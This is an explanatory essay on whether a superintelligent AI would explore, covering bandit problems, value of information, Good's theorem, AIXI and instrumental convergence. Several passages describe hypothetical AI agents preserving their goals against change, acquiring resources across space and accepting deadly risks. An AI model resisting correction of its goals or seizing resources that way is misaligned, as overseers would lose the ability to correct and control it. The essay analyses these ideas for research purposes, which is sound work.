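# Whether a highly capable AI would explore, and what dangers and costs it would accept

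## What is exploration, and when is it worth its price?

Exploration is acting to learn something while giving up what the best action known so far would have brought. Its counterpart, exploitation, is taking the action that looks best on present knowledge. Researchers use the two terms mostly in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns by trial and reward, but the choice is much older than the field. A fishing crew gives up a day at a familiar fishing ground to try a new one, and a drug company takes chemists off a proven compound to work on an untried one.

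A highly capable AI would face this choice on a larger scale. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes artificial superintelligence as a system more intelligent and cognitively capable than large organisations of humans. Such a system might be able to direct spacecraft, deep-sea vehicles and laboratories, and it would have to decide whether what it might find was worth the cost and danger. Nobody has built one, so claims about what it would do rest mostly on argument and on formal models, many borrowed from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty.

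### Two levers

A player has a machine with two levers. The left lever pays 6 coins on every pull. The right lever, which the player has never tried, has a one-in-five chance of paying 10 coins on every pull and a four-in-five chance of never paying anything. A single pull shows which is true. On average, the first pull of the right lever pays 2 coins.

A player with one pull left should take the 6 coins. Trying the right lever costs 4 coins on average (the 6 forgone, less the 2 expected), but a player with more pulls left can then stay with whichever lever turned out better, which brings an average of 6.8 coins a pull instead of 6. Each later pull recovers 0.8 of a coin, so five recover the full 4. With six or more later pulls, the player does better on average to try the right lever straight away, even though the trial will find nothing four times out of five.

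Mathematicians call puzzles of this kind bandit problems, after the slot machine's nickname, the one-armed bandit. They leave out much of what real exploration involves. In this one, the player knows exactly what might be wrong with the right-hand lever, one pull removes all doubt, and nobody gets hurt.

### What counts as exploring

"Seeking new data" covers several activities that differ greatly in the resources they take and the risks they carry. Suppose an AI needs to know whether a certain alloy would work as the hull of a vehicle on the floor of an ocean trench. It could search existing records for engineers' tests of the alloy. It could compute how the metal would behave by simulating it under pressure. It could observe a new place by lowering instruments into the trench to measure temperature, salinity and currents. Or it could intervene by casting a sample, loading it until it cracks,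 and repeating the test with a different mixture.

Searching and computing use mostly time and electricity, and neither requires the AI to send anything anywhere. But a simulation shows only what follows from its data and model. If the model omits some form of corrosion, running it for longer will not reveal that corrosion. Observation can bring in facts that nobody has recorded, but it requires a vehicle, which may be lost. An experiment changes the thing being studied, which makes it good at telling causes from coincidences but also lets it do more damage.

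All four can be exploration, since each uses up something the AI could have put toward the best option it knows of. But an AI that wants information wouldn't necessarily travel to get it, because it might find what it needs in an archive.

Exploring to learn also differs from expanding to gain resources, though the same spacecraft could do both. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that an agent would want information in order to make better decisions, and he gives a separate argument for why it would gather matter and energy. Von Neumann probes, hypothetical spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material they find, belong mainly to the second argument. An AI that already knew where every planet in the galaxy was could still send probes to mine them. A telescope, by contrast, yields knowledge of places without taking anything from them. An argument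 that an AI would spread through space therefore doesn't establish that it would be curious.

Danger needs a similar division, according to who bears it. If a submersible implodes in a trench, the loss falls on whoever sent it, but a microbe that escapes from a laboratory may kill people who never agreed to the experiment. Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis (the study of how to make practical decisions under uncertainty), discusses this difference in "On Making Life and Death Decisions" (1980, reprinted in Howard and Matheson 1984). He imagines a pill with, say, a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing whoever takes it, instantly and painlessly, and asks whether a person should swallow it for $1,000. He shows how that person could work out an answer from their own preferences about income and length of life. But he argues that only the person at risk, or an agent they have chosen,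 may ethically use this method, and that imposing a large enough risk on someone without their consent is a kind of assault. This restriction is an ethical premise that does not follow from the calculation, so an AI that maximised some quantity would respect it only if its goals or constraints included it.

### What the information is for

An agent may want knowledge as a final goal, which it wants for its own sake, or as an instrumental goal, which it wants because it helps with a final goal. One of Bostrom's examples is an agent whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. This agent has no interest in chemistry for its own sake, but it might study the chemistry of silicon closely if better chips would let it calculate more decimals.

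The standard way of pricing information applies to the instrumental case. Bostrom gives the usual definition: the value of information is the expected result of the best decision made with the information, minus the expected result of the best decision made without it. In symbols, with *a* for an action and *e* for what the agent might observe:

Value of information = Σ P(*e*) × max over *a* of E[result of *a* | *e*] − max over *a* of E[result of *a*]

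The left-hand term is an average over everything the agent might observe, with each possible observation weighted by its probability P(*e*), and the agent can pick a different action in each case. In the right-hand term, the agent must pick one action now.

Suppose an engineer must choose between two designs. Design A is certain to yield 60. Design B has equal chances of yielding 100 if it works and 0 if it fails. Without further information, A is better because B yields only 50 on average. Now suppose someone offers to reveal beforehand whether B works. Half the time it will, and the engineer will build B and get 100. The other half of the time it won't, and the engineer will build A and get 60. The average is then 80. Perfect information raises the expected result from 60 to 80, so the engineer should pay less than 20 for it but not more.

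Real tests make mistakes, and their value falls faster than their accuracy. If a test is right 80 per cent of the time, whether B works or fails, a favourable result gives B an expected yield of 80 and the engineer builds it. After an unfavourable result, the engineer builds A. The average yield is 70, so the test is worth 10. If the test is right only 55 per cent of the time, a favourable result raises B's expected yield from 50 to 55, which is still below A's 60, so the engineer builds A whatever the result. This test gives some information about B, but it is worth nothing because it cannot change the decision.

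Perfect information is also worth nothing when it can't change the decision. If design A had yielded 105, there would be no value in knowing for certain whether B works, because A would be better even if B worked. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock and attaches itself there permanently. It then has few decisions left for a brain to improve, and it digests part of its own brain.

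The value of information in this sense therefore differs from its amount. *Planning to Be Surprised* (Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber, 2011) measures learning by information gain, or how far an observation changes the agent's probabilities. Learning whether B works provides one bit of information whether design A yields 60 or 105, but in decision theory it is worth 20 if A yields 60 and nothing if A yields 105. An agent that maximised information gain could therefore behave quite differently from one that maximised profit in the same laboratory.

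Howard had made this point in "Information Value Theory" (1966), the paper that gave the method its name. He observed that communication theory assigns the same information to losing all one's assets on the stock market and to having whale steak for supper if the two are equally probable, though they are far from equivalent to a decision-maker.

Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. The company knows neither its own cost of doing the work, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, nor the lowest rival bid, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. Its best bid is 1.25, with an expected profit of 27/96. Howard then supposes that a clairvoyant can reveal either number. Knowing its own cost would raise the company's expected profit by 1/96, while knowing the rival bid would raise it by 27/96, doubling it. The rival bid's range is only twice as wide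 as the cost's, but knowing the bid is worth 27 times as much because the company can act on it far more effectively. It can bid just under the rival when that price is high enough to expect a profit, and otherwise stay out.

Knowing both numbers is worth 29/96, slightly more than the two separate values added together, since a company that knew both would never take a contract at a loss. So valuing each unknown separately can understate the value of investigating them together. Howard also pointed out that no survey or experiment can do better than perfect knowledge, so the most a company should pay the clairvoyant is also the most it should pay for any real investigation of the same question. For an AI considering an expedition, this limit can be easier to work out than the value of the expedition itself. If the limit is below the expedition's cost, the AI can rule the expedition out before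 anyone designs an instrument.

### Free information

In the example of the two designs, the test could be worthless but it could not do harm. The statistician I. J. Good proved that this holds in general in his note "On the Principle of Total Evidence" (1967). He was responding to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked ten years earlier why we should prefer a probability based on more evidence when each probability is correct relative to its own evidence. Someone betting on a horse, for example, can work out its chances from the jockey's name alone or from everything they know. According to Torsell's reconstruction in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024), Good answered that an agent who can make a free observation before choosing always expects to do at least as well as one who chooses at once.

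The table applies the proof to the two designs. Each cell is a design's yield multiplied by one half, the probability of its column.

| | Test shows that B works | Test shows that B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always build A | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Always build B | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Build whichever is better after the test | 50 | 30 | 80 |

An agent that chooses without looking gets the total of a single row, while an agent that looks first can take the largest cell in each column. These largest cells always add up to at least the best row's total, because each is at least as large as that row's cell in the same column. The two sums are equal only when one action is best, or tied for best, whatever the observation turns out to be. In that case the observation has zero value because it could not improve the decision.

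If the agent revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, then the average of its possible later beliefs, weighted by the chance of reaching each, equals its present beliefs. The cells of a row therefore add up to exactly what the agent now expects from that action. Without this equality, the calculations for the informed and the uninformed agent would be about different things.

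The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. It also assumes that the agent updates by Bayes' rule, and knows that it will do so and will then choose well. Observing takes no money or time and carries no risk, and it does not change the options or what they yield. That last assumption is plausible for reading a thermometer but much less so for an experiment. Bostrom adds two idealisations that often fail in practice, namely that the agent does not value knowledge or ignorance for its own sake and that other agents cannot see into its mind. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) showed that the result still holds when the agent is not certain of what it has observed. Philosophers have also described agents that rationally decline free information, and *Counterexamples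 to Good's Theorem* calls the theorem's conclusion plainly false when taken without its presuppositions.

Good's guarantee covers only the expected benefit, calculated from the agent's own probabilities. A sound test can still mislead in a particular case, and an agent with badly mistaken beliefs may expect a benefit that will not come. Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician who published a forerunner of the proof in 1931, distinguished actual gains from expected ones. According to Torsell, one of her arguments shows that a bettor with more evidence actually wins at least as much over a series of bets, assuming the bettor's probabilities match the real frequencies of the events. Her other argument drops most of that assumption and shows only that the expected gain is larger. Frank Ramsey had proved even earlier that free knowledge is beneficial in expectation, in "Weight or the Value of Knowledge"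 (Ramsey 1990), a two-page note unpublished in his lifetime.

One objection to Good's theorem is that Ayer's puzzle was about using evidence one already has, while Good proved something about acquiring more. Good replied that consulting one's own records is itself an observation, and that the proof covers it as long as the consulting uses almost no resources. For an AI with a vast archive, this means that the least demanding exploration is searching what it already holds. The theorem doesn't establish how far to go once looking requires substantial resources or carries risk, as every expedition does.

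### Why a longer future favours learning early

The loss from making a discovery comes once, while the benefit recurs with every later decision the discovery improves. In the example of the two levers, the trial costs 4 coins and returns 0.8 on each later pull. A player with 20 pulls who tries the right-hand lever at once has 19 pulls left to benefit from and comes out 11.2 coins ahead on average. If the player waits until the tenth pull, only ten remain, and the advantage shrinks to 4 coins. At the fifteenth pull it is zero, and after that the trial is a mistake. The lever and the player's ignorance of it stay the same throughout, so the advantage shrinks only because fewer pulls remain.

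This treats a coin in the distant future as equal to a coin now. Most formal models of agents instead use a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a reward once for each step it lies in the future. With a factor of 0.9, a coin on the next pull counts as 0.9 of a coin, and one on the pull after that as 0.81. Discounting can express impatience, but Sun and colleagues also interpret the factor as the chance that the agent will still be there after each step, so a factor of 0.9 means a 10 per cent risk, at every step, of having to leave the environment for good.

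If the game has no fixed last pull, whether the trial is worth its cost depends on the player's discount factor. At 0.9, all the later pulls together weigh as much as 9 pulls made now, so the trial, which costs 4 coins, brings back 7.2. At 0.8, they weigh as much as 4 pulls, so the trial brings back only 3.2 coins and the player shouldn't try the right lever. The trial breaks even at a discount factor of five-sixths, or about 0.83. Two agents with the same goal and the same beliefs can therefore disagree about whether to explore because one gives more weight to the far future or expects to last longer.

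The case for learning early depends on the knowledge staying useful and the price of learning not falling. If the levers changed every few pulls, an early discovery would soon be out of date. And if waiting for three pulls cut the price of the trial from 4 coins to 1, the player with 20 pulls would gain 0.6 of a coin by waiting. An AI that expected cheap, sturdy deep-sea vehicles in ten years might reasonably put off exploring the ocean trenches until then, even if it planned to exist for a million years.

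### Traps

So far the worst outcome of exploring has been a wasted pull, but exploring can also lead an agent into a trap, which is a situation it cannot leave, such as its own destruction. Suppose that the first pull of the right lever may wreck the machine before it pays anything, so that neither lever ever pays again. At a discount factor of 0.9, pulling the left lever for ever has a present value of 60 coins, and trying the right lever has a present value of 63.2 coins if the machine survives. If the chance of wrecking the machine is about 5 per cent, trying the right lever is no longer worth more than staying with the left.

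A longer future increases both what the player could gain from the discovery and what the player would lose with the machine. At a discount factor of 0.99, the tolerable risk rises to about 11 per cent, and in this example it never exceeds 12 per cent, however patient the player is. Good's theorem doesn't apply to this choice because it covers only free observations, and an observation that may destroy the observer isn't free.

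Traps are also a problem for learning in general, because an agent cannot find out by trial and error which actions are fatal and has to rely on what it already believes.

### The Bayes-optimal agent and AIXI

A Bayes-optimal agent handles all of this in a single calculation. It chooses the whole plan of action with the highest expected reward, given its prior beliefs (the probabilities it starts with) updated on everything it has observed. Its estimate for the plan "try the right lever, then keep the better one" already accounts for the value of what the trial would reveal, the discount on later coins and the chance of a trap, so it needs no separate drive to seek novelty.

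AIXI is the most general agent of this type. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, introduced it in 2000 as a mathematical model of an agent that considers every computable environment (one whose responses a computer program could generate) and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) states that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. The paper also describes AIXI as a formal definition more than an algorithm. No computer can run it exactly, so proofs about AIXI apply to real systems only by analogy.

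Even this ideal does not fix how much an agent should explore. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, notes that a Bayes-optimal agent may at some point judge that the expected payoff doesn't justify exploring further. With some starting beliefs, it makes that judgment at the very beginning. Jan Leike and Hutter, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), constructed a "dogmatic prior", under which AIXI is nearly certain that any departure from a given course of action will bring zero reward forever. As long as the given course promises even a modest reward, the agent never explores, which is optimal according to its own beliefs, and so it never meets the evidence that would correct them.

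## Would almost any goal give an AI a reason to explore?

An AIXI agent with a dogmatic prior never explores, because its beliefs keep it from doing so. An agent with more ordinary beliefs might also not explore if its goals gave it no reason to. But several researchers argue that almost any goal would make an agent want to learn about the world. Their claim is an instance of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share many instrumental goals. If instead only a few unusual goals gave an agent a reason to explore, nobody could predict whether a future AI would explore without first knowing its goals.

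### From a goal to a need for information

To choose actions that serve its goal well, an agent must predict where each action would lead. Those predictions depend on facts about the world, some of which the agent doesn't know. If learning one of these facts could improve its choice, the fact has positive value by the formula for the value of information. This reasoning doesn't depend on what the goal is, so it applies to an agent that wants to win at chess as much as to one that wants to cure malaria.

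Some information is useful for most goals, but it doesn't follow that a great deal is, or that any of it is worth a voyage to the bottom of the sea. A few goals would even give an AI a reason not to explore. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* page gives the examples of an AI that wants to use as few resources as possible and one that wants to be as unintelligent as possible.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out an early version of the wider thesis in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He calls the shared tendencies "drives" and expects them in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests an inner urge. He notes that filing a tax return helps people with many different aims, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it. Unlike an instrumental reason to explore, an urge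 could persist after exploring had stopped being useful.

Omohundro's main example is a robot that wants only to win chess games. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, he argues that such a robot would have a strong reason to explore its own workings closely before altering anything. An improvement to its software would make it play better from then on, but an error that subtly changed its goals would do equally lasting damage. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he adds that the robot would want money for chess books and tutors, which would teach it what people already know.

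The 2013 essay also describes an "exploration drive". More resources allow better results for most goals, and a system that acquires them sooner can use them for longer and keep rivals from taking them. Omohundro infers that systems would search for new resources and, since most resources are in space, would explore space and try to reach each region first.

This drive gives an agent a reason to learn where the resources are, but no reason to study a barren moon. Omohundro treats the desire for information separately and expects systems to satisfy it by trading, spying, breaking in or building better sensors. Most of these are ways to get knowledge that somebody else already has. His argument is informal, and he does not estimate how strong any of the drives would be.

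### When knowledge is not worth having

Bostrom also expects agents to value many kinds of information as a means to their goals, but he sets several limits on this. The simplest is that some knowledge is useless to the agent. He gives the example of an agent with inconsistent beliefs. If its probabilities break the rules of probability theory, a clever bookmaker can offer it a set of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. Bostrom points out that an agent that expects to meet no such bookmaker, or that never bets, loses little by leaving some inconsistencies in place, and it saves the effort of finding and removing them.

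An agent with reliable expert advice may also have little need to find things out for itself. An AI that could trust the oceanographers' charts would gain nothing by surveying the same trench. The strength of this limit on exploration depends on whether experts have answered the question and whether the agent can tell that they are right, so it is weakest in places where nobody has been.

Acquiring knowledge also takes time and effort, and keeping it takes storage and processing. Bostrom illustrates this with the sea squirt, which digests part of its brain once it has settled.

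Finally, an agent may prefer not to know certain facts, either for its own sake or because it would be better off not knowing them, given how others respond. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow gives an example of the second case in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). Sia, an imaginary superintelligence, wants only paperclips. Yesterday a team of analysts, whose predictions are never wrong, studied her program. If they foresaw that she would later hand over one paperclip, they gave her 100 in advance. They will tell her what they predicted before she decides whether to hand one over, unless she gives them 90 paperclips not to.

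If Sia knew the prediction, keeping the one paperclip would leave her better off whatever the prediction was. So she would keep it, and the analysts would have foreseen this and given her nothing. If she doesn't know the prediction, and treats her own choice as evidence of what the analysts foresaw, she will hand the paperclip over and expect to have received the 100. So if Sia can't control her later choices, she will give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction, and end up with 9 instead of none. If she could bind herself in advance to hand over the paperclip whatever she learned, she wouldn't need to avoid the prediction and would end up with 99. Good's theorem on free information doesn't apply here because other agents can see into Sia's mind.

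Bostrom also lists reasons why a superintelligence without rivals might leave a technology undeveloped. It might foresee no use for the technology, or find that developing it would take too many resources, especially if it heavily discounts the future. One of its final goals might forbid the development. It might have made a binding commitment not to pursue the technology, or fear what the technology could do if its own control later broke down. Any of these could also be a reason not to do a piece of research.

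At the other extreme, an agent might have goals with no natural upper limit and be in a position to become the first superintelligence. Bostrom argues that such an agent would place a very high value on improving its own thinking, because doing so might let it shape the whole future to suit its preferences. Under his limits, then, an agent could want anything from hardly any new knowledge to an enormous amount.

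### Thirty-two paperclips

Even an agent with a small goal might keep gathering information after achieving it. Bostrom describes an agent that wants to make 32 paperclips and has made them. It can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification, so it uses spare resources to keep checking, and would correct any mistake it found. It may also gather more resources for further checks. Each check is less useful than the one before, but Bostrom argues that the agent would continue as long as no other action had a higher expected utility.

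The checking will continue forever only if several conditions hold. Some doubt must remain after every check, and the agent must be able to correct any mistake it finds, since otherwise the result couldn't change anything. The checks must not put the paperclips at more risk than they remove. The agent must also place no value on saving time or energy, or on being finished.

That last condition is fragile. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance of a mistake, and each check has a 90% chance of catching any mistake that remains. The first check raises the chance of success by 0.9 of a percentage point, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. These gains never reach zero, so an agent that loses nothing by checking will check forever. But if the agent loses one ten-thousandth of the value of success with each check, equivalent to a drop of 0.01 of a percentage point in its chance of success, it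 will stop after two.

Even the agent that never stops checking explores only in a limited way. It gives up nothing by checking, because no other action would serve its goal better. It might study optics to find out whether its camera could be faulty, but only to become surer that there are 32 paperclips.

### A galaxy of cheesecakes

An agent would have much more to explore if, unlike the paperclip agent, it had to find out which things best satisfy its goal. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake. It can rule out things that clearly aren't cheesecake, such as sugar cubes, but it can't calculate the best recipe in advance, so it has to try anything that might plausibly be the best.

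This AI controls a billion galaxies. It might spend its first million years using up one galaxy on trials, never making exactly the same cheesecake twice. It would also investigate every technology with the slightest chance of helping. Once it expects almost nothing from further improvements, it would switch all at once to turning the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it has found, and eat that same kind until the end of time.

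The example has the same structure as the two levers, with a future so large that using up a galaxy to learn is a small sacrifice. The trials use about a billionth of the AI's resources, so they are worthwhile if they improve the final recipe by more than about one part in a billion. The AI would look insatiably curious to an observer during its first million years, but later it would not explore at all.

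Yudkowsky and Soares say this pattern depends on the AI valuing cheesecakes by their number and tastiness, on a recipe's tastiness being hard to work out but staying the same once learned, and on the AI having no preference for variety. If its tastes drifted, it would have to go back to sampling. If it wanted titanium cubes instead, which are easy to define, it could skip the tasting and would only need to learn how to make more of them. They don't expect a real superintelligence to care about cheesecake, and they predict that its preferences would be wildly complex. An AI with many different preferences might finish exploring for some of them long before others, so the switch could be more gradual.

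The cheesecake trials have an obvious purpose, but people have also made valuable discoveries while investigating things for no particular reason. Nobody can list the benefits of such exploration beforehand, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent could still calculate when it is worthwhile by studying past cases in which information turned out to be unexpectedly useful and learning what they had in common. It might then always investigate a strange squawking noise, but examine a discoloured patch of ground only when that took little time or effort. This extends the instrumental case to exploration without a specific aim. The argument works best where there is a track record. In an environment unlike any the agent knows, its estimate of how often surprises prove useful would depend heavily on its prior beliefs.

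### Desires chosen at random

Gallow's paper tests instrumental convergence more formally. He first distinguishes what would be useful to have from what would be rational to pursue. He writes that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. Similarly, a complete map of the ocean floor could be somewhat useful to many agents that would never find it worth making.

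One reply is that such things would have little downside for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires. An agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no time to spare for self-improvement, however quick. Gallow's answer seems only partly right. How much an agent minds spending time and energy on a survey depends on its goal, but greater ability can reduce the amount it needs to spend, whatever the goal.

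To find out what rationality alone makes likely, Gallow chooses Sia's desires at random. He gives every way the world could turn out a number for how much she wants it. Every outcome's number has the same average and is as likely to fall a given distance above it as below it, and knowing one number doesn't help predict the others. He then proves that in a single choice between two acts, such as launching an expedition or staying at home, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one.

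With three or more options, Sia can be biased towards acts that leave less to chance. This happens if the utilities of all the outcomes are drawn at random from the same bell curve. The expected utility of an act with many possible outcomes is an average of many random numbers, so it tends to fall near the middle. The expected utility of an act with one certain outcome is a single random number, so it is more likely to be very high or very low. The certain act is therefore the most likely to be the best option and also the most likely to be the worst, and Sia chooses the best. For example, if one act has a certain outcome and two others each have four equally likely outcomes, the certain act is the best of the three about 40 per cent of the time and each of the others about 30 per cent.

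This bias counts against exploring mainly when the expedition's own course is unpredictable, and only slightly when Sia can observe safely. If she stays at home, she is still uncertain about what is in the trench, and she never finds out. Looking adds no uncertainty about the trench, so long as she has already settled what she would do after each possible finding. It does add the chance that she will lose the vehicle or misread the instruments. Gallow doesn't discuss exploration, but he concludes that the bias counts against cognitive enhancement, which he thinks leaves more to chance because Sia can't know how she will choose afterwards.

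Gallow also finds a bias towards choices that allow more choices later, which favours exploring. In his example, a different prize is available each day, and the game ends when Sia takes one. If there are ten prizes and she must take the last if she reaches it, the first is her favourite only one time in ten, so she waits nine times in ten.

An observation can also open up choices. In the earlier example of the engineer with two designs, an engineer who can't test has only two plans, to build A or to build B. A free and perfectly accurate test adds four more plans because the engineer can choose a design for each of the two results. There are eight possible outcomes, depending on whether the engineer tests, whether B works and which design the engineer builds. If Sia were the engineer and her desires for all eight were drawn independently from one bell curve, she would take the test about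 58 per cent of the time. The figure isn't higher because random desires can include a dislike of testing.

A bias towards having more choices can lead an AI to take deadly risks. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she is still alive. If her desires are random, she is much more likely to play, despite the one-in-six chance of death, because playing can lead to many more choices.

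The remaining bias he finds, in many simple decisions, is towards keeping one's present desires. This could give an agent a reason to avoid discoveries that might change what it wants. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

Gallow finds no general bias towards cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources, and concludes that the convergence thesis is mostly false. How much this weakens the case for exploration depends on whether random desires are a good model of an AI's goals. Gallow assumes they are for the sake of argument, but notes that an AI trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task. Sia, whose desires are random, cares about each detail of the world separately. The cheesecake AI ranks all outcomes by a single quantity, so learning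 how to increase that quantity helps it in a huge range of situations. If real AI systems acquire goals like the cheesecake AI's, many of them could share a reason to explore. That reason would come from how people build the systems as well as from rationality.

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin raises a different difficulty. He argues that Bostrom's case needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. This matters for exploration because a survey that finds no ore brings a mining company no closer to having any. The survey promotes the company's goal only in the sense that, before anyone knew the result, doing it made success more likely.

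### Does optimal planning contain a drive to learn?

In the cases discussed so far, whether an agent explores depends on its goals and circumstances. But Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that AIXI-like planning inherently includes a drive to reduce uncertainty about the environment, which they identify with curiosity.

Their argument uses Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible future. It also uses empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions determine what happens next. Empowerment is high where the agent can bring about many distinguishable outcomes and low where everything it does leads to the same result. The paper connects the two through a quantity called variational empowerment:

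Variational empowerment = empowerment − gap between the agent's present policy and the optimal policy

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the gap is a KL divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. As Self-AIXI learns, its policy approaches the optimal one and the gap shrinks to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi infer that both Self-AIXI and AIXI maximise variational empowerment. They derive the link to curiosity by rewriting AIXI's choice of the most valuable action as a choice of the most probable one, under a rule that makes more valuable actions more probable. This lets them describe AIXI in the terms of active inference, a theory in which agents act to reduce a quantity that includes prediction error.

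The proof assumes that the true environment is among those the agent considers possible and that the agent has unlimited computing power and memory. It also assumes that the agent can approximate empowerment well enough, which is difficult in practice. The paper reports no experiments.

Even under these assumptions, the mathematics supports a narrower conclusion. When the gap reaches zero, variational empowerment equals ordinary empowerment, whether that is high or low. The agent has then learned the optimal policy, but it has not necessarily moved to a place where its actions make more difference. The gap also measures how far the agent is from acting optimally, not how much it has yet to learn about its environment.

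Hayashi and Takahashi illustrate the drive with a choice between two regions that offer the same short-term reward. The first gives the agent many actions and partial knowledge, while the second gives it fewer actions and less information. They suggest that an agent that seeks only external reward might be indifferent, whereas an empowerment-seeking agent would prefer the first. But a reward-seeking agent that plans far ahead could also prefer the first region, because what it discovered there might bring more reward later.

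Optimal planning does not always favour learning. AIXI may never explore if it uses Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, even though that prior gives every computable environment some probability and so never rules out the true one.

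## Would an AI want discovery for its own sake?

The reasons to explore given so far treat knowledge as a means to something else, but people often want to know things for no further purpose. *maximal curiousity is not useful*, a blog post about the aims developers should give an AI, mentions a child who learns about dinosaurs only out of love for them. An AI that had knowledge as a final goal would sometimes accept costs and dangers that an AI that valued knowledge only as a means would refuse.

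In the game with two levers, a player who cares only about coins needs at least six later pulls to make up for the 4 coins that trying the right-hand lever costs on average. A player who also values finding out what the lever does, at 2 coins, needs only three later pulls. A player who valued the discovery at more than 4 coins would try the lever even on the last pull, when the knowledge could no longer be useful.

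Curiosity also raises the risk worth taking. At a discount factor of 0.9, a player who values the discovery itself at 2 coins would accept up to about an 8 per cent chance of wrecking the machine, compared with about 5 per cent for a player without that curiosity.

### Three things called curiosity

Nate Soares distinguishes three meanings of "curiosity" in *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. It can be a pleasure that people value for its own sake, a drive that evolution gave humans because it led to useful behaviour, or the behaviour itself, noticing a surprise and attending to it until it makes sense. Soares thinks an AI would probably have to behave this way to achieve anything difficult. But he argues that this doesn't imply the AI would value learning for its own sake, and he suspects it wouldn't.

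He makes the same point about survival. An AI that has to fetch coffee can work out that it will fail if a truck hits it, so it can reject any plan that involves walking in front of trucks without needing to fear death. Similarly, an AI might look into an odd instrument reading because the reading suggests that its model of the world is wrong, and a wrong model would spoil its plans.

In *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind can seek new information by calculating its value, and they think a superintelligence would most likely do so. Many people, they write, overlook this possibility and assume that a mind must either delight in discovery or take no interest in anything new. One of their reasons for expecting calculation is that human curiosity is poorly tuned. For a long time people were satisfied with the explanation that lightning came from an angry Thor,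 while students who learn how lightning works often find the mathematics boring, though it is far more useful. The human sense of wonder is much older than science, and evolution has had no time to adjust it. An AI that calculated the value of information could turn to new kinds of knowledge as soon as it had evidence that they were valuable.

They also argue that an AI without the pleasure of curiosity would have no reason to give itself that pleasure. They compare the pleasure to a drug that makes people feel delighted whenever they open a car door. People open car doors to get in and drive somewhere. The drug wouldn't make them better at buying groceries, and it might lead some to open and close the door without ever getting in.

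Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI would most likely decide what to investigate by cold calculation, but they don't regard this as guaranteed. Training might mix some instrumental strategies into a language model's final goals, as they think evolution did with humans. An AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts about what to investigate, though they doubt that these would be much like human curiosity.

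They add that even an AI that started with a curiosity drive might choose to replace it with a more efficient calculation. This is plausible if the AI regards the drive as a tool for getting something else, but much less so if it values discovery itself. In their example, an AI that wants titanium cubes refuses to become a seeker of happiness because it judges the change by its current goals, and the change would mean fewer cubes. An AI that wanted discovery could refuse to give up that goal for the same reason, since giving it up would probably mean fewer discoveries. It might well use calculation as a means of discovering more.

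The argument that an AI would decide whether to explore by calculation is strongest for an AI that has never wanted discovery for its own sake. Whether an AI comes to want it depends largely on how people train it.

### Would training put the drive there?

One commenter on Soares's post accepts that a superintelligence could produce curious behaviour by planning, but asks how it would become a superintelligence. A curiosity drive gives a system extra reward on top of what it gets from its task, which lets it practise freely and improve its abilities. The commenter therefore expects powerful AIs to have such drives unless developers make a big effort to leave them out.

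A system at the start of its training can't calculate the value of information well, because it knows almost nothing about what it might find or what the findings would be good for. It needs some other reason to try things. This is a good objection to any argument that considers only the fully trained system.

Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher (Brain Inspired, *BI 151 Steve Byrnes*, 2022), assumes that a brain-like AI would need a reward for curiosity early in training, but thinks developers could probably turn it off later. *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, part of a series on AI systems that work like brains, divides the brain into a large part that learns from scratch and a small part that steers the learning by sending rewards. In Byrnes's view, an AI that knew a lot about the world and was trying to invent a better solar cell would already have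 learned from experience that seeking out surprises helps with inventions.

Turning off the reward wouldn't necessarily remove the desire, because a reward works by changing the system during training, and those changes remain when the reward stops. Training might have produced an AI that seeks surprises because they lead to better solar cells, or one that wants surprises for their own sake. The two would behave alike as long as surprises kept helping with solar cells, but only the second would still want a discovery that was plainly useless, like the one on the last pull of the lever.

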